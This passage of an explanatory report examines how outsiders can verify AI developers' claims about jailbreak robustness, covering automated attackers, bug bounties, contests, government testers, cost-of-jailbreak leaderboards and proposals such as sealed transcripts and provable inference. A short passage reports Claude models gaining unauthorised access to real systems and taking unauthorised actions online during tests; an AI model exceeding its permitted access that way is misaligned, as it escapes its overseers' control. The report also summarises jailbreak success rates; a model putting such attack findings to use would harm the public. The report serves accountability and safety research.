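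The product may change while outsiders are testing it. Fable 5 has had at least four sets of safeguards under one name, and at first Anthropic altered its answers about AI research without telling users. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a developer's chatbot on Monday, but the same messages fail on Friday. It is hard for the researcher to tell whether the developer repaired the classifier, moved the researcher's account to a different model, or changed nothing and the chatbot's answers varied by chance.

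Cost also makes the test hard to check. One full run of ExploitBench takes about 115,000 messages at Anvil's average of about 2,800 per task. If the attacker and target together cost ten cents per message, the run would cost about $11,500. Repeating it on a second model, or on the same model after an update, would cost as much again.

Finally, outsiders rarely see the transcripts. If the developer reports four successful jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, outsiders cannot check whether the judge missed another forty without reading the chatbot's replies.

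These obstacles make it much harder to confirm a claim of robustness than to refute one. A single jailbreak that others can reproduce proves that a system can be broken, even if the researcher used a weak attacker and had a small budget. But if the same researcher finds no jailbreak, that is little evidence of how the system would do against Anvil.

### The security case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, because a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it and can remain useful for a long time. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak shared on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer therefore can't assume that an old transcript is safe to publish, even if it has fixed the model the transcript came from.

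Transcripts of failed attacks can help criminals too. A log of thousands of wordings that records which ones the classifier blocked would show roughly where the line falls between what it blocks and what it allows. The attacker itself, Anvil, is more dangerous still, because someone who stole it could find new jailbreaks within hours instead of having only the one in a stolen transcript.

Giving outsiders a model without safeguards also carries risks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cybersecurity safeguards and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken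 unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. Careful testers can reduce this risk, but the institute, a specialised government body, had not eliminated it.

Developers have a strong security reason to withhold transcripts and attacking models, but that reason doesn't cover everything they leave out. Criminals would learn very little from the number of sessions, the successes on each task, the judge's error rate or the reason the testers stopped, yet these are the details readers need most. Secrecy protects a company's reputation as well as its safeguards, so readers can't tell from the omission alone which one the company meant to protect.

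### The goal that Anthropic set and judged itself

Anthropic's goal of matching its bug bounty with an internal method shows how much an outsider can check. The full wording is in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of targets from its safety roadmap. The company would judge success through its own report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. It completed the goal on October 6, 2026 and announced this on October 19, with a short summary of the results. A longer account of Anvil followed in November.

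| What Anthropic stated | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|
| It set the goal in February, with a deadline of January 1, 2027 | The wording and dates, which are public |
| Its system won 23 of 24 comparisons with the best human submission and tied the other | Nothing directly, because the questions and submissions are secret |
| The system took 24 to 48 hours | Nothing directly |
| Its findings were more substantial in aggregate | Whether this judgement follows from the published figures, if the figures are right |

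Publishing the goal eight months in advance made the result more credible because Anthropic could not quietly choose an easier opponent after seeing the results. Anthropic also left the original wording online, so anyone can compare it with the outcome.

The goal concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes a test against only its biological weapons classifiers. This may not matter much, because an attacker that does well against the biological classifiers would probably do well against the chemical ones too, but readers have no chemistry results to check.

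The test was also vague, because "more substantial in aggregate" does not specify how many comparisons the system had to win, or whether one severe jailbreak outweighs several mild ones. If the system had won 14 comparisons and lost ten, Anthropic could have argued for either verdict. It won 23 and tied one, so the vagueness hardly matters if the company scored both sides fairly.

To check the scoring, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic tested the human submissions against three generations of classifiers, which its summary does not specify. Participants write jailbreaks for the classifiers they face. If Anthropic replayed those jailbreaks against the other generations but let its own system adapt to each one, people were at a disadvantage in up to two-thirds of the comparisons. The comparison was much fairer if people attacked every generation directly.

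The bounty participants know more than other outsiders, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the models and classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. A participant who believed Anthropic had scored their best submission too low would therefore need the company's permission to publish the evidence.

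To meet its goal, Anthropic had to report that an automated system could break its classifiers within two days. That result reflects badly on the classifiers, but Anthropic had a public deadline to meet, which gave it a reason to overrate the attacker. The usual worry is that a developer will test with an attacker that is too weak, but here the developer may have made its attacker look too strong. That would also lend too much weight to any later test in which the same attacker finds nothing.

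### What outside checks can verify

Several kinds of outside testing already exist, and each takes some of the choices away from the developer.

| Outside check | What it can verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Whether independent people can find flaws under the developer's rules | How hard they tried, and whether the developer scored them fairly |
| Government testing before release | Whether the safeguards resist experts with inside access | For the public, most of the details |
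| Tests through public access | Whether the product on sale can be broken | Exactly which version the testers attacked |
| Tests of downloadable models | Whether the model itself can be broken, by anyone and at any time | How well a company's guarded service would resist |

#### Bug bounties and contests

A bounty pays people for successful attacks, so the attackers have no stake in a good result for the developer. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives accepted participants free access to a model that reflects its latest one and has the same classifiers. But the company chooses the participants and the questions, and it decides what to pay according to its "sole criteria and discretion". A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but if nobody succeeds, the public learns little unless the company publishes how many people tried and for how long.

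An outside company can run a contest to test models. The security company Gray Swan runs a public Arena in which people try to break guarded models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company opened a prompt-injection challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, so Gray Swan depends on the companies whose models it tests. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with unguarded models, for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

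Contests also need enough skilled attackers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. A contest that nobody wins is therefore becoming weaker evidence of robustness, unless the organisers can show that skilled people took part.

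#### Government testers

The American and British institutes have had better access than any other outsiders whose work Anthropic has described. Anthropic gave them classifier scores, versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and documents on its classifiers' design and known weaknesses. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences.

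Outside testers found serious flaws. In one case, they developed a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could have patched that jailbreak alone, but it restructured its safeguards because the whole class of attack was a problem. Such testers choose their own attacks and can judge the results themselves, so they can tell a strong defence from a weak test much better than a reader of the developer's report can.

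But the public often hears about the institutes' findings from the developer. Anthropic wrote the account of these flaws in 2025, and it was also the source for the American institute's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A company is unlikely to make an outright false statement, because the institutes could contradict it, but it can still choose which findings to describe. Anthropic calls the work voluntary, so the institutes may also have to consider whether harsh publicity would end their access.

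UK AISI, the British institute, publishes some of its own research. It says its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers succeeded using only information about whether the system blocked each input. The attack also succeeded against an OpenAI classifier. Inside access makes testing more effective, but this result shows that outsiders can sometimes break strong safeguards without it.

#### Tests through public access

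Academics and nonprofits can test the products that customers use. They choose the attacker, judge and budget independently of the developer, and they can run the same test on competing products.

For its leaderboard, FAR.AI took known jailbreaks apart, built a toolkit that recombined the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

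| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, or $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

Testing all four models with the same toolkit partly addresses the objection that a weak test can make a defence look strong. If the toolkit had been useless, all four would have done well. Since it broke two of them with little effort, the other two must be better defended, at least against attacks of this kind. A developer that tests only its own model cannot offer this evidence.

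The dollar figures are less informative about determined attackers because they apply to attacks that take little effort or skill. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The toolkit also recombined known techniques, so a developer that had trained its classifiers on those techniques would do better against the toolkit than against new ones.

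#### Downloadable models

A model with downloadable weights is the easiest to check, because anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot alter, monitor or withdraw. Different organisations can also examine the same model. In April 2026, the American institute CAISI measured the capabilities of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and placed it about eight months behind the best models. In May, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published their test of the model's safeguards.

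DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly, including requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They then used three simple attacks, which they estimated would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The first, the old public jailbreak, succeeded on 100% of requests, and the other two succeeded on 99.6%. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers had substance as well as a compliant tone.

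A reader who saw only the results for direct requests would have thought the model very safe. Other researchers can check the alarming jailbreak result without DeepSeek's permission by running the public jailbreak on a downloaded copy of the model. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so this test would not repeat their conditions exactly. But if the jailbreak also works on the copy, the weakness is in the model and not only in the company's service.

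Checking a developer's results by downloading the model works best where safeguards are weakest. A person who downloads a model can run it without any separate classifier and has no account for the developer to ban. The protections behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest claims exist mainly in services that those companies control, so nobody can test them by downloading a model.

### Proposals for checking a developer's own test

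#### Registering the test in advance

Medical researchers register a trial before it starts so they can't hide it or change its main measure after seeing the data. A developer could do the same for a red-teaming campaign by publishing the number of sessions, the judge, the threshold for success and the rule for stopping beforehand. Anthropic's roadmap goal was a loose version of this.

Registration would make it much harder to run ten campaigns and publish only the best result, but a developer could still register a test with a weak attacker. Criminals could also learn from a detailed plan which attacks the developer won't try, so parts of it might have to stay sealed until the test is over.

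#### Letting an outside body run the attacker

An independent team working inside the company could run Anvil or GPT-Red itself and see the attacker, budget, judge and target without taking any of them out of the company. Anthropic says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It has promised to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence.

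Evaluators whom the developer selects, pays and can dismiss share some of its incentives. They would also need permission to publish an unwelcome conclusion, even if they had to leave out the details of an attack.

#### Sealing the transcripts for auditors

A developer could show its transcripts only to a few auditors. So that any later edits could be detected, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the complete log on the day the test ended. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the code. The auditors could recalculate the hash to confirm that they had the original log, then read a random sample of replies to estimate the judge's error rate. But a hash can't reveal sessions that the developer never put in the log, so the auditors would also have to compare the log with the computing records.

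Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. Under its voluntary safety code, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers can read the unredacted text. The company's list of changes to the code adds that public versions must show where the company removed material, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and it has a procedure for staff to report violations. Many people who could recognise a false statement therefore have access to the reports. But a Risk Report is the company's own account of its tests, and someone who reads all of it has still not checked the transcripts.

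#### Planting weaknesses

If an outside body planted the flaws used to measure an attacker's detection rate, only that body would know what they were. The developer would not have to hand over its attacker or publish any transcripts.

Anthropic does something comparable when it tests its methods for detecting misaligned models on models it has deliberately made misaligned. It has published findings from this work, though it admits to having done less of it than intended. There the company is testing its own methods, whereas an outside check of red-teaming would need somebody else to plant the flaws. The developer would also have to run its attacker with the same effort as in an ordinary campaign. Otherwise it could spend ten times its usual budget on the check and pass with an unrealistically high score.

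#### A common standard

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that every leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer can already defend against, so a company can't object that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A model that fails has a known, avoidable weakness, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. If developers train on the published techniques, passing will become weaker evidence of robustness each year.

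#### Proving which model gave a reply

Even a perfect test is of little use to customers if the company then serves a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today have no way to check this. It presents FlashProve, a system that produces cryptographic proofs of which model generated a reply. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of a particular model, and can then attach to a reply a proof that it came from that model. If the testers recorded the same fingerprint, customers would know that they were using the model that was tested.

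Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But customers wouldn't need a proof for every reply. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of replies, proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it, and would take about as much work as 21,000 to 28,500 ordinary replies. The provider must not know in advance which replies the customer will check, or it could use the right model for those alone.

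A proof about the main model would not cover the classifiers, the system prompt or the account monitoring. The provider could remove a classifier and still produce valid proofs, so a full check would need commitments for those parts too. Anthropic has built an internal system that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a particular model. That helps the company detect tampering, but customers still have to trust it.

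### What law and voluntary codes require

In late 2026, the main rules encourage outside testing more than they require it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they may do it themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. The voluntary White House commitments that Anthropic joined in July 2023 included "internal and external security testing". Anthropic presents its bug bounty as consistent with those commitments and with a G7 code of conduct. A company can satisfy all of these rules without letting an outsider rerun its automated attacker or read the transcripts.
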